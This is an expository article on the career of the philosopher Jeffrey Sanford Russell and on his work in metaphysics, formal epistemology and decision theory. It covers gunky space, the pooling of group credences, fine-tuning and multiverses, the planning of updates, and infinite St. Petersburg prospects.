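# Jeffrey Sanford Russell: career and work in metaphysics, decision theory and ethics

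## Training, university posts and ties with Oxford

Jeffrey Sanford Russell is a professor of philosophy at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. He started out in metaphysics, logic and the philosophy of science, and now does much of his work in formal epistemology, decision theory and ethics. People concerned with the long-term future read him mainly for one paper, "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism". Many of them hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. Projects to protect the far future often have a very small chance of making a difference, but an enormous payoff if they do. The paper is about whether such small chances of enormous payoffs should determine what a sensible person does.

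### What he works on

In *Getting To Know Our Faculty*, USC Philosophy's set of short interviews with its teachers, Russell gave three questions when asked what he was working on. Together they give a fair idea of his fields.

One question was whether there are "material objects with fuzzy edges". This belongs to metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like at the most general level. A cloud, for example, has no obvious last droplet. It might lack a boundary or have a sharp one that nobody can find, or there might be many clouds overlapping in the same place, each with its own exact edge. Asked for his strangest views, Russell said that he at least leaned toward thinking that there was a first millisecond at which he became pretty tall, and that infinitely many material objects occupy exactly the place where his body is. He also leaned toward believing in eternal and objective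 moral truths, which would mean that ethical questions have right answers regardless of what anyone thinks.

Russell also asked what people should believe when they cannot tell what information they have or what it supports. This question belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief. Formal epistemologists represent degrees of belief, called credences, as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow, for example, should have credence 0.7 in no rain. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for learning, your new credence in a claim after learning E should equal your old credence in it given E. If you thought rain 80 per cent likely given a falling barometer, and you then see the barometer fall, your credence in rain should become 0.8. The rule assumes that you can tell what you have learned, but Russell asked about people who can't.

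His remaining question was what to do when an action has a small chance of huge effects. This question belongs to decision theory, which studies how to choose without knowing what will happen. Decision theorists treat each option as a prospect, described by the outcome it yields in each possible state of the world. They measure how good each outcome is by a number called its utility. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The orthodox advice is to choose the prospect with the highest expected utility.

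Suppose a health charity can spend its money in one of two ways. A proven treatment will save 10 lives for certain. An untested vaccine has a 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If utility is simply the number of lives saved, the treatment has an expected utility of 10, and the vaccine has

0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20.

The vaccine has the higher expected utility, although it will almost certainly fail. But the definition doesn't require utility to be proportional to the number of lives saved. If saving 10 lives has a utility of 10 and saving 2,000 has a utility of only 900, then the vaccine's expected utility is 9 and the treatment's is higher.

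The choice of scale matters a lot when the numbers are extreme. If each life again counts equally, and the vaccine has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives, its expected utility is 1,000, a hundred times that of the treatment. To maximize expected utility, the charity must let ten people die in order to fund a vaccine that will almost certainly fail. Fanaticism, in the philosophers' sense, is roughly the view that such trades are worth making whenever the payoff is large enough.

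### From New York to Los Angeles

Russell took his doctorate at New York University in 2011 with the dissertation "Possible Worlds and the Objective World", according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Jeffrey Sanford Russell*. He was already in print by then. "The Structure of Gunk", about the possibility that space has no points, came out in *Oxford Studies in Metaphysics* in 2008, and an article with the same title as the dissertation followed in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2015. (Anyone using that bibliography should skip its 2014 chapter on competitive sport, moral development and peace, which appears to be by another J. S. Russell.)

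Russell taught a course on the *Foundations of Arithmetic* in Oxford's Trinity term (April to June) of 2014. In that book, the German logician Gottlob Frege set out to derive arithmetic from logic. By that autumn Russell was teaching logic at USC. He returned to Oxford in June 2015 for a conference on religious epistemology, where he commented on "The Rev'd Mr Bayes and the Life Everlasting", a talk by the Notre Dame metaphysician Peter van Inwagen. Oxford Podcasts lists USC as Russell's university.

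Russell still works at USC. As of 2026, he is listed as Professor of Philosophy in *Full-Time Faculty*, the philosophy faculty list of USC Dornsife, the university's college of arts and sciences. The list gives eight research areas for him, including logic, metaphysics, ethics and the philosophy of religion.

Ethics has become a larger part of Russell's work. On his homepage in spring 2021 he named logic, metaphysics, epistemology and decision theory as his main subjects, and wrote that much of his work "applies technical tools to traditional philosophical questions". Ethics appeared only in connection with his projects at the time, on large and infinite numbers and on normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about what will happen. A couple of years later he listed ethics among the fields that took up most of his time. Recent titles in PhilPeople's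 *University of Southern California School of Philosophy* reflect this: "The Value of Normative Information" and, with Frank Hong, "Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation", both from 2025, and "Fixing Stochastic Dominance", forthcoming in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

Around autumn 2023 Russell was Director of Graduate Studies for USC's School of Philosophy. By then he had also served as placement director, helping new PhDs find academic jobs. He mentioned neither role in spring 2021, which suggests but does not prove that he took them on later.

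### Teaching

He has taught The Limits of Logic more often than any other course, seven times between 2014 and 2023, and has been drafting a textbook for it since at least 2021. He describes its subject as the limits of what can be said, proven, calculated or counted, and each verb brings to mind a famous theorem. Alfred Tarski proved that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent and usable set of axioms settles every question about the whole numbers. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, contains all the real numbers. Cantor's theorem is closest to Russell's later research, where infinite payoffs and infinite populations cause problems for expected utility.

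His other regular course is Probability and Rational Choice, in which undergraduates study credences and choices using tools from psychology, economics, statistics and philosophy. Russell told USC Philosophy that once you have the tools "you see how they matter for everything".

Artificial intelligence appears by name once in Russell's list of courses, in the spring 2017 seminar "Minds and Machines: The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence". He taught another seminar, "The End of the World", in spring 2021. "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" first circulated as a working paper the same year.

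### The people he writes with

A good deal of Russell's work is joint, and two people account for most of it.

John Hawthorne is Provost Professor of Philosophy and Linda MacDonald Hilf Chair at USC. The university announced his appointment and that of the political philosopher Jonathan Quong in USC Dornsife's *Developing a New Philosophy*. He and Russell have written four papers together. "Groupthink" (2015) is about how a group should pool its members' differing credences. "General Dynamic Triviality Theorems" followed in 2016 and "Possible Patterns", a paper on metaphysics, in 2018. Hawthorne and Russell taught a graduate seminar, "Puzzles and Models", in spring 2020, and their latest joint paper appeared in 2022.

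That paper has a third author, Yoaav Isaacs, who also shares four papers with Russell, all since 2021. The earliest is "Infinite Prospects", on gambles with infinitely many possible payoffs. "Updating without Evidence" appeared in *Noûs* in 2023 and "Counting Your Chickens", written with Adam Lerner, in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2024. Russell worked with Hawthorne during his years in metaphysics and the theory of credence and moved into decision theory with Isaacs, though the division is not strict.

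*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell 2022) argues that the existence of life in a universe whose physics seems fine-tuned for life is evidence that there are many universes. Ian Hacking and Roger White had argued that it is not. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell prove two theorems to show that any reasonable way of updating one's credences supports their conclusion. The editors of *Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly anthology of philosophical articles, selected the paper from the literature of 2022 for Volume 42.

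Several other people, including Lerner, have written one paper with him. Lara Buchak, the third author of "Groupthink", is best known for a theory of rational choice that lets people give more weight to the worst outcomes than expected utility theory allows. Andrew Bacon, a Professor of Philosophy at USC who works on logic, language and metaphysics, taught a seminar called "Identity Confusion" with Russell in autumn 2016. Their 2019 paper, "The Logic of Opacity", deals with a puzzle of Frege's: Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can, even though the two names refer to the same man. Bacon later turned down Oxford's Wykeham Professorship in Logic, which Leiter Reports called a "notable retention for USC" (*USC's Andrew Bacon turns down the Wykeham Professorship in Logic at Oxford*, 2026).

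Russell returned to the philosophy of religion through work with Charity Anderson. In *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence*, Anderson and Russell (2021) ask whether the facts that many people do not believe in God and many feel God to be absent are evidence against God's existence. They use a probabilistic account, on which a fact is evidence against a hypothesis if it is less likely given the hypothesis than given its denial. They also reply to two reasons for dismissing the argument. Some say that hiddenness is only a special case of the problem of evil, so anyone who has dealt with evil has nothing further to answer. Others say that it counts at most against God in general and does not affect more specific conceptions of God. Anderson later wrote a short book on the subject, *Divine Hiddenness and Evidence for God* (2025), which treats the whole problem in the same probabilistic terms.

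### The Global Priorities Institute

Russell's best-known connection with Oxford is a loose one with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). The institute opened at the university in 2018 for philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. Its staff wrote on the long-term future, the risk of human extinction, AI, animal welfare and charitable giving. They also ran twenty academic workshops and a working paper series that included outside authors. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, according to the institute's *History of GPI*.

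That history ends with a list of publications that marks staff with an asterisk and research affiliates with a hash sign. Russell's name has neither mark, which places him among the outside authors who published in the working paper series. Buchak, who contributed a paper on risk and charitable giving, is also in this group. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page does not list Russell among its staff, affiliates or advisers either, but it shows only who was there near the end. The publication list is better evidence because it covers all seven years, and on that evidence he was neither a member nor an affiliate.

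The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) issued Russell's "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" as working paper 17-2021. In it, he thanks a GPI workshop and the institute's work-in-progress group. On 25 April 2022, GPI and the Forethought Foundation, which supported academic work on the same questions, named it best overall paper in the institute's *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* (2022). Economists were considered as well as philosophers. The runners-up were Jack Spencer, on the ethics of having children; Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen, on training people in effective altruism; and David de la Croix and Matthias Doepke, on the optimal size of a population. The final version of Russell's paper appeared in *Noûs* in 2024, according to PhilPeople.

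GPI's own philosophers were also working on the subject. Hayden Wilkinson had written "In Defence of Fanaticism", Christian Tarsney wrote "Against Anti-Fanaticism", and Teruji Thomas wrote "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" with Nick Beckstead. Russell contributed to the debate while based in Los Angeles.

Russell also had an older tie to GPI's concerns. In his USC interview, he named Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" as a text that had had a big impact on him. Singer argues in the essay that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to prevent suffering and death, however far away. Singer later sat on GPI's board of advisers.

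## Early work on space, possible worlds and evidence

Russell writes on his homepage that he "started out in metaphysics, logic, and philosophy of science" and now does "a lot of work in formal epistemology, decision theory, and ethics". His publication dates suggest that the change was gradual. Apart from a chapter on sport that appears to be by another J. S. Russell, every paper before 2015 in the Philosophie.ch bibliography is about space or possible worlds. The first about probability is "Groupthink" (2015), and for several years afterwards he published on both probability and his earlier topics. Papers on choice appear from about 2019.

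Russell's method changed less than his subjects. In much of this work he takes a few principles that each look harmless, proves that they can't all be true, and works out what we would lose by giving up each one.

### Space without points

On the usual picture, space consists of points. A point has no size and no parts, and a line or a ball is made up entirely of infinitely many points. Russell (2009), in *The Structure of Gunk*, calls this "pointy" space. (The published volume is dated 2008, but his own copy is dated February 2009.) The philosopher A. N. Whitehead favoured a rival picture without points, in which every region has some positive size and contains smaller regions. The metaphysician David Lewis gave the name "gunk" to anything that divides forever without reaching smallest parts.

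One reason to take gunk seriously is a puzzle about touching. Suppose two blocks are in perfect contact. If space is pointy, there are points at the boundary between them. If neither block occupies those points, the blocks aren't touching. If both do, two solid things are in the same place, and if only one does, it is hard to see why that one. Gunky space has no boundary points, so the puzzle doesn't arise. Physics also offers some encouragement, since differences between fields at single points don't matter in quantum mechanics. Russell also thought that a precise theory of gunk might capture common-sense reasoning about space, which matters in linguistics, cognitive science and artificial intelligence.

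The trouble starts with sizes. Take a line one inch long and mark off the quarter inch in the middle. That leaves a piece on either side. Mark off 1/16 inch in the middle of each, then 1/64 inch in the middle of each of the four pieces that remain, and so on forever. The marked stretches have a total length of

1/4 + 2 × 1/16 + 4 × 1/64 + ... = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2 inch.

In pointy space, the points outside the marked stretches account for the other half inch. But gunky space has no points. Every region, however small, contains a stretch of line, and every stretch of line overlaps a marked one. So nothing is left over, and the marked stretches make up the whole inch even though their total length is only half an inch.

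Frank Arntzenius and Peter Forrest had independently found arguments of this kind, but both relied on assumptions about the geometry of space. Russell proved a more general result. It says that these five claims are inconsistent:

1. Every region is part of itself, and a part of a part is a part.
2. There is a countable stock of basic regions (one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) from which one can build every open region, meaning every region that includes none of its own boundary.
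3. No region is a mere boundary; every region has a part strictly inside it.
4. Some region has a finite positive size, and a whole is never larger than the sum of its parts, even when there are infinitely many parts in a numbered list.
5. Every region has parts as small as you like.

The proof starts with a region of size M. We number the basic regions inside it, then choose a part smaller than M/4 from the first, a part smaller than M/8 from the second, and so on, so the total size of the parts is less than M/2. Anything that overlaps the original region contains one of these basic regions, and so overlaps one of the chosen parts. The chosen parts therefore leave no gap and together make up the original region, whose size, M, is more than twice their total size.

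Russell regards the first claim as beyond reproach and sets aside the second and fifth, since giving them up leads to very exotic spaces. That leaves three ways out. Arntzenius gives up the third claim. His space contains a region of "dust" half an inch in size that has no interior and is scattered everywhere, though it contains no points. Forrest changes the theory of parts and wholes instead. In his space the marked stretches make up something smaller than the inch, but no part of the inch is left over. Russell calls this "an unnecessarily drastic concession".

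He adds his own solution, which is to give up the fourth claim. The sizes of finitely many pieces still add up, but those of infinitely many pieces need not. The obvious objection is that someone could fill the marked stretches with pudding one after another and end up with more pudding than they had served. Russell replies that we already accept sudden jumps at infinity. If you paint an endless stack of numbered pages one by one, infinitely many pages are blank after every step, but none is blank at the end. Another drawback of his proposal is that, for some regions, the simpler parts no longer determine the region's size. One of his examples could consistently have any size from 1/3 to 5/6 of an inch.

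Russell thinks Arntzenius's space is much the best for physics, but that the merely additive kind may suit common-sense reasoning better. Chen (2023) takes up the same problem in *Infinitesimal Gunk*, proposing a space in which every region divides further and some regions are infinitely small. Chen thanks Russell for comments on several drafts.

### One world, two possibilities

*Possible Worlds and the Objective World* (Russell 2013) begins with two scenarios. In the first, a cosmic reset wipes out the universe when you finish reading the essay. The last 14 billion years then repeat exactly, with a duplicate of you in the distant future. In the second, the reset has already happened, and you are the duplicate. The scenarios share the same overall history, two matching runs of events one after the other, and differ only in which run contains you.

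Haecceitism is the view that there are such differences. Lewis wanted to allow for both possibilities without adding a second possible world. On his theory, what could have happened to you depends on your counterparts, the people in other possible worlds who are similar enough to represent you. A world with two matching runs contains two counterparts of you, one early and one late, so this one world provides two ways things could be for you.

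This is puzzling, because many philosophers think a possible world just is a way things could be. If the two are different, it's unclear what possible worlds are for. Russell answers that the world includes only the genuine facts, not everything that is the case. It is a genuine fact that there are two matching runs. It is also true that you are in the first one, but this isn't a further genuine fact. Lewis's claim about counting possibilities then becomes the claim that reality contains no genuine facts about individuals beyond the roles they play. Anyone who thinks it is an objective matter which of two duplicates they are will reject it.

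Most of his other early papers are on related topics. In "Actuality for Counterpart Theorists" (2013) he defends Lewis's theory against the charge that it can't make sense of the word "actually". "On Where Things Could Be" (2014) is about Leibniz's argument against absolute space, which depends on whether everything in the universe could have been somewhere else. "Qualitative Grounds" (2016) and "Quality and Quantifiers" (2018) explore the view that all fundamental facts are general. "Indefinite Divisibility" (2016) returns to touching blocks and compares the endless division of matter with the endless generation of sets in mathematics. "Composition as Abstraction" (2017) treats wholes in the way some followers of Frege treat numbers, and "Temporary Safety Hazards" (2017) is about how we could know which time is present. "Possible Patterns" (2018), with John Hawthorne, shows that several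 natural ways of saying there are no gaps among the possibilities conflict with one another. In "The Logic of Opacity" (2019), Russell and Andrew Bacon work out what logic would look like if Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman really were an exception to the rule that identical things share all their properties.

### Pooling credences

Suppose Ann and Bob must act together and need a single set of credences about whether it will rain (R) and whether the barometer will fall (E).

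| | R and E | E without R | not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Bob | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The obvious policy is for Ann and Bob to average their credences. Suppose the barometer then falls. If they update the average by conditionalization, their joint credence in rain becomes 0.21/0.50 = 0.42. If they instead update separately first, Ann's credence in rain becomes 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and Bob's becomes 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, which average to 0.30. The result depends on the order because Ann thought a fall in the barometer four times as likely as Bob did, so averaging first gives her opinion four times the weight of his, while averaging afterwards weights them equally.

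Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how a group can lose money this way. The board of Acme Corp is divided into two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these figures. Everyone treats the two ventures as independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of that at 5/9, so the board accepts. After the anvil factory fails, the stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board members' average credence that it will fail is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. Had the anvil factory succeeded, a matching second bet would have had the same result.

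So the group's credences, like each member's, should change by conditionalization, and it shouldn't matter whether pooling or learning comes first. Many people would also expect the group's credence in a claim to depend only on the members' credences in that claim. Russell and colleagues point out that only a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one member's credences, meets both conditions. They also prove that no rule for two people can meet the learning requirement, treat both people alike, and always keep a credence on which they agree.

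Two kinds of rule remain. Under the Fixed Prior rule, the group starts from some chosen set of credences and conditionalizes on whatever all its members are certain of (or, in another version, on whatever any of them is certain of). This ignores every opinion short of certainty. The Geometric Rule uses more of what the members think. For each fully specified possibility, you multiply the members' credences and take the nth root, where n is the number of members, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For Ann and Bob, rain with a falling barometer gets √(0.40 × 0.02) ≈ 0.09 before rescaling, and a falling barometer without rain gets √(0.40 × 0.18) ≈ 0.27. The second is three times the first, so once the barometer falls, the joint credence in rain is 0.25. If Ann and Bob update first, their credences in rain are 0.5 and 0.1, and the rule again gives 0.25.

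The Geometric Rule protects Acme by giving each of the four combinations of success and failure a credence of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, so the board turns down the first bet. One drawback is that this departs from the 5/9 on which every member agreed. The rule also lets a single member veto a possibility by giving it zero credence, and its answer can change if the group divides up the possibilities less finely. Still, Russell and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that meets the learning requirement, treats all members and all possibilities alike, responds smoothly to small changes of opinion, and leaves the group's credences alone when everyone agrees about everything.

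They conclude that philosophers who want equals to "split the difference" when they disagree should reconsider simple averaging. If conditionalization matters, people need to compare their opinions on a whole subject rather than one claim at a time, and may have to move away from a credence they already share. The *Philosopher's Annual* selected the paper for its anthology, according to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's notice *Associate Editor Lara Buchak featured in this year's Philosopher's Annual*.

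Russell and Hawthorne's "General Dynamic Triviality Theorems" (2016) applies similar reasoning to conditionals. Lewis had shown that absurd results follow from the appealing view that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. Russell and Hawthorne showed that such results follow even with weaker assumptions about updating than his.

### Is life evidence for many universes?

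"On the Probability of Plenitude" (2020) is about plenitude, a relative of Lewis's view that all possible worlds exist. Plenitude says roughly that every possible pattern of things turns up somewhere in reality. Metaphysicians usually ask whether such a view is true, but Russell used the mathematics of random structures to ask how probable it is. He concluded that, on natural assumptions, plenitude is fairly probable before we look at the world. Evidence about particular things can count against it, though general evidence can't.

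*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* starts from a similar asymmetry, and cites a 2020 paper by Russell, evidently this one, for a key definition. You can learn by looking that there are brown horses, but not that there are no blue horses anywhere. Evidence of the first kind always favours a bigger reality, sometimes absurdly strongly. Suppose there is either one universe or 10^100 of them, and you initially give the multiverse a one-in-a-million chance. Then you learn that someone has read a certain 410-page book of random letters. This is hugely unlikely either way, but it is nearly 10^100 times likelier in the multiverse, so the multiverse becomes all but certain. The evidence you get from listening to music or eating a sandwich would have much the same effect.

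The fact that life exists somewhere therefore easily supports a multiverse. Ian Hacking and Roger White objected that we know something more specific, namely that *this* universe has life. Hacking imagined a gambler who sees a double six and concludes that there have been many rolls that evening. The gambler is wrong, because earlier rolls don't make *this* roll any more likely to be a double six. White argued similarly that our universe had the same small chance of supporting life however many other universes there are.

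Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell agree that we can't ignore the more specific evidence, but they deny that White has shown what it supports. Each universe could have a label on the outside, where its inhabitants can't see it. Universe One has the same chance of containing life however many others there are. But people inside don't know that theirs is Universe One, so it doesn't follow that "my universe has life" has that same probability for them. Two ways of referring to one thing can call for different credences, as "Superman" and "Clark Kent" do for Lois Lane. White later stopped putting the argument this way and spoke instead of what "I" observe.

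Evidence about one's own place in the world is called self-locating evidence, and there is no agreed theory of it. They applied three leading rules to a toy example. There is either one universe (probability 2/3) or four (probability 1/3). Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours, with at most one person in it. You find yourself in a black room. The table gives the factor by which this raises the odds of four universes, first if every room is sure to have an occupant and then if each room has only a 1/10 chance of having one. The second case stands in for fine-tuning.

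| Rule | How it weights each possible world | Life certain | Life unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | By whether anyone has your evidence | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Self-Indication | By how many people have your evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Self-Sampling | By the proportion of people who have your evidence | 1 | 3.4 |

All three favour the multiverse when life is unlikely, but each is uncomfortable to accept. Self-Sampling, for example, can raise a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction to near certainty, because a long future would contain so many people who aren't you.

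The two theorems are meant to cover rules that nobody has thought of yet. They assume that what each universe is like is independent of the others, that duplicate universes provide the same evidence, and that the rule depends only on differences in evidence. If p is the chance that a universe contains life, then by the first theorem our evidence favours n universes over one for any number n greater than 1 and less than 1/p. For example, if n = 2 and p = 1/10, the chance that exactly one universe has life is 0.1 with one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 with two. Once we know that exactly one has life, we can't tell from our evidence whether there is also an empty one, so the evidence favours two universes over one.

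The second theorem removes the upper limit on n but also assumes that if every universe had life, our evidence wouldn't favour there being just one. The authors admit that this assumption could fail. Independence could fail too, for instance if a God wanted life in at least one universe and didn't care which. The authors have a strong case that Hacking and White's reason is bad, but a weaker case that fine-tuning itself matters. Under Self-Indication, our evidence supports the multiverse to the same degree whether life is rare or guaranteed.

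Russell's 2021 paper with Charity Anderson on divine hiddenness takes the same probabilistic approach to evidence. In "Sleeping Beauty's Evidence" (2024), he discusses a well-known puzzle about a woman who wakes up without knowing what day it is.

### Planning what to believe

In "How Much Is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher" (2019), Russell applied decision theory to the theory of knowledge. Pragmatic encroachers think that knowledge is harder to get when more is at stake. You might know that the bank is open on Saturday if little depends on it, but not if you'll lose your house if you're wrong. They also tend to think that you can act on what you know. Russell used decision theory to work out what "high stakes" would have to mean for both ideas to be true. The paper came out two years before "Infinite Prospects", his first paper with Isaacs on gambles.

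"Groupthink" assumed that individuals should conditionalize. In "Updating Without Evidence", Isaacs and Russell (2022) ask what happens when people can't reliably follow such a rule. "Believe all and only truths" is a poor plan, even though the truth is the best thing to believe, because you will end up certain of falsehoods if you try to follow it. So they treat an updating rule as a plan you choose in advance, and judge it by how accurate your credences will probably be if you *try* to follow it. An earlier theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace shows that the best plan is to conditionalize if you can always tell what you have learned.

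Suppose you are waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. If it's your friend, you will recognize them. If it's a stranger, half the time you will mistake them for your friend, and you can't detect the mistake by introspection. Isaacs and Russell show that you do better to plan to have credence 2/3 that it's your friend when it is, and to be certain that it's a stranger when it is. This plan beats the one that seems natural, which is to be certain when it's your friend and stay at 0.5 when it isn't. You will apply the "friend" part of the plan both to your real friend (probability 1/2) and to a stranger you mistake for them (probability 1/4), so 2/3 is the right credence. You will apply the "stranger" part only when it really is a stranger, so certainty is right in that case.

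The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, squares the distance between your credence and the truth, so lower is better. The natural plan has an expected score of about 0.31, and the better plan about 0.17. Yet the better plan doesn't amount to conditionalizing on anything. In the friend case, you change your credence without becoming certain of anything new, and you end up less confident than in the stranger case, even though a friend is easier for you to recognize.

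Isaacs and Russell get such results by supposing that you guess which situation you are in and then do what your plan says for that situation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the method but calls it a "bizarre way of modelling conditionalization". Isaacs and Russell say the guess can be a mere aid to calculation, as long as it gives the right probabilities for your mistakes, and they don't insist that anyone actually makes such guesses.

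On this account, evidence comes last, if at all, whereas theories of rational belief usually start with your evidence and have you adjust your credences to fit it. Suppose you look at a clock with twelve unmarked positions, and your guess about where the hand is pointing is equally likely to be right, one position too early or one position too late. The best plan is then to conditionalize on the hand's being at its true position or next to it. Those three positions work like your evidence, but only because of the errors you are prone to make. In the café example, nothing works like evidence.

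In their last example, even the best plan depends on which measure of accuracy you care about. Your brother is in a music competition, and if he wins, he has a 90 per cent chance of getting into the Juilliard School. But you are so emotionally involved that you can only be certain he'll get in, be certain he won't, or have a credence of 0.5. On the Brier score, if he wins you should aim for certainty that he'll get in, which has an expected penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. On the logarithmic score, certainty in a falsehood carries an infinite penalty, so even a small chance of that mistake means you should stay at 0.5, however good the news.

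## Infinite gambles, dominance and small individual effects

### A gamble without a fair price

Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, you win 2^n dollars, so you get $2 for heads straight away, $4 if it takes two flips and $8 if it takes three. This is the St. Petersburg gamble, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Its expected payoff is

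1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + ... = $1 + $1 + $1 + ...,

which is infinite. If you simply maximize expected money, you should give everything you own for a ticket, although you have only one chance in 16 of winning more than $16.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2021) say they think the natural response of blaming the infinite value is a mistake. They describe a woman called Lin, who values each extra dollar equally, however many she has. She ranks gambles with finitely many possible outcomes by expected value. She also prefers one prospect to another whenever it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

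Suppose the game stopped after n flips and paid nothing if there had been no heads. That shorter game is worth exactly $n to Lin. The full gamble never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than $n for every n. But it isn't worth an infinite sum, true love, or anything else that is better than every finite sum. The gamble always pays a finite amount, so anyone who traded one of these for a ticket would be certain to end up worse off.

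So no outcome could be worth exactly as much to Lin as the St. Petersburg gamble. The gamble is an improper prospect, meaning that it is strictly better than each of its possible outcomes. Ordinary gaps in the available outcomes could be filled. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands six is worth a sixth of a dollar to her, and although no coin has that value, a mint could make one. Some theorists have proposed adding infinite numbers to the utility scale, but each new number would either exceed every finite sum or not, so none would match the gamble's value.

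### Two tickets

This is a problem for theorists who want to give every prospect a utility, but it isn't obvious that Lin should care. Russell and Isaacs therefore describe a case in which her preferences cost her money.

Lin holds a St. Petersburg ticket, A. Someone across town offers to swap it for ticket B, which depends on a different coin, and to add $100. The round trip costs $50. The tickets offer the same chances, so B with a net gain of $50 is better than A, and Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. The swap would now bring her $116, while A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home with A, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, because any payout would have been finite. By following her preferences at each step, she has ended up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

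A shrewder Lin would foresee all this and not go. But suppose the owner of B will visit her unless she pays $50 to prevent it. The visitor will tell her what A has paid out, then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she would accept, whatever A had paid out. She now thinks B minus $100 is worse than A minus $50, so she pays to keep the visitor away. She would have been $50 better off letting the visitor come and refusing the swap.

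Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any question whose possible answers can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end, if each answer has some chance of being true. If B is at least as good as A given every answer, then B is at least as good as A overall, and if B is also strictly better given some answer, then it is strictly better overall. Lin prefers B given any answer to "What did A pay?" and prefers A given any answer to "What did B pay?" The principle therefore implies that she should strictly prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. Two independent copies of any other improper prospect would lead to the same contradiction.

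Bounded utility, which sets a maximum and a minimum on the value of any outcome, avoids the problem. As a crude example, suppose money is worth its face value to Lin up to $1,024 and anything beyond that adds nothing. The first ten flips each contribute $1 to the value of the gamble. The 1/1,024 chance of going past ten flips contributes another 1/1,024 × $1,024 = $1, so the gamble is worth $11. Lin will want B if she learns that it paid $16 and A if she learns that B paid $8, so she can't predict which she will prefer once she knows the result.

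### Should we accept the principle?

When there are only finitely many answers, the principle is essentially the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and also if the Democrats won, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. The finite version is central to expected utility theory, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for it support the infinite version equally well.

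One reason is that people who violate Savage's principle can end up like Lin, choosing a plan that is sure to do worse than another they could have chosen. This argument applies however many answers a question has. Questions with infinitely many answers are also ordinary. For example, before you look out of the window, there is no finite list of exactly what you might see.

Another reason concerns the value of information. I. J. Good proved that, in ideal conditions, people who maximize expected utility never expect to lose by getting free information before they choose. By her own standards, however, Lin would do better to commit herself to the swap than to find out what B paid and then decide. Suppose a friend with the same credences and values has seen the result and can only advise her. The friend will tell her to keep A, and she will want to ignore the advice, even though the friend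 knows everything she knows and more.

A defender of unbounded utility, which sets no limit on how good outcomes can get, might reply that choices at different times don't have to fit together. Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a game, who can each act sensibly even though together they lose. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would undermine the argument for Savage's finite principle just as much. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had a reply specific to infinity, pointing out that when there are infinitely many options, each may be worse than some other, so you can't be blamed for choosing an option that is worse than another. But Lin has only a few options, and none of them is sure to beat staying at home.

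You could also reject Savage's principle, as Lara Buchak does. Russell and Isaacs set this view aside and argue only that if you accept the principle for finite questions for the usual reasons, you should accept it for infinite ones. This is still a problem for most defenders of unbounded utility, because they usually take expected utility theory for granted in finite cases.

Bounded utility also has strange consequences. The philosopher Vann McGee pointed out that if utility has a ceiling, then for some future date, you should give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. An imagined Methuselah would trade a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the life was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they don't fit a bounded scale. Russell and Isaacs agree that the Snickers preferences seem weird and Methuselah's seem fine.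 They are moved even more by similar cases about saving large numbers of people from harm, and they admit, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think."

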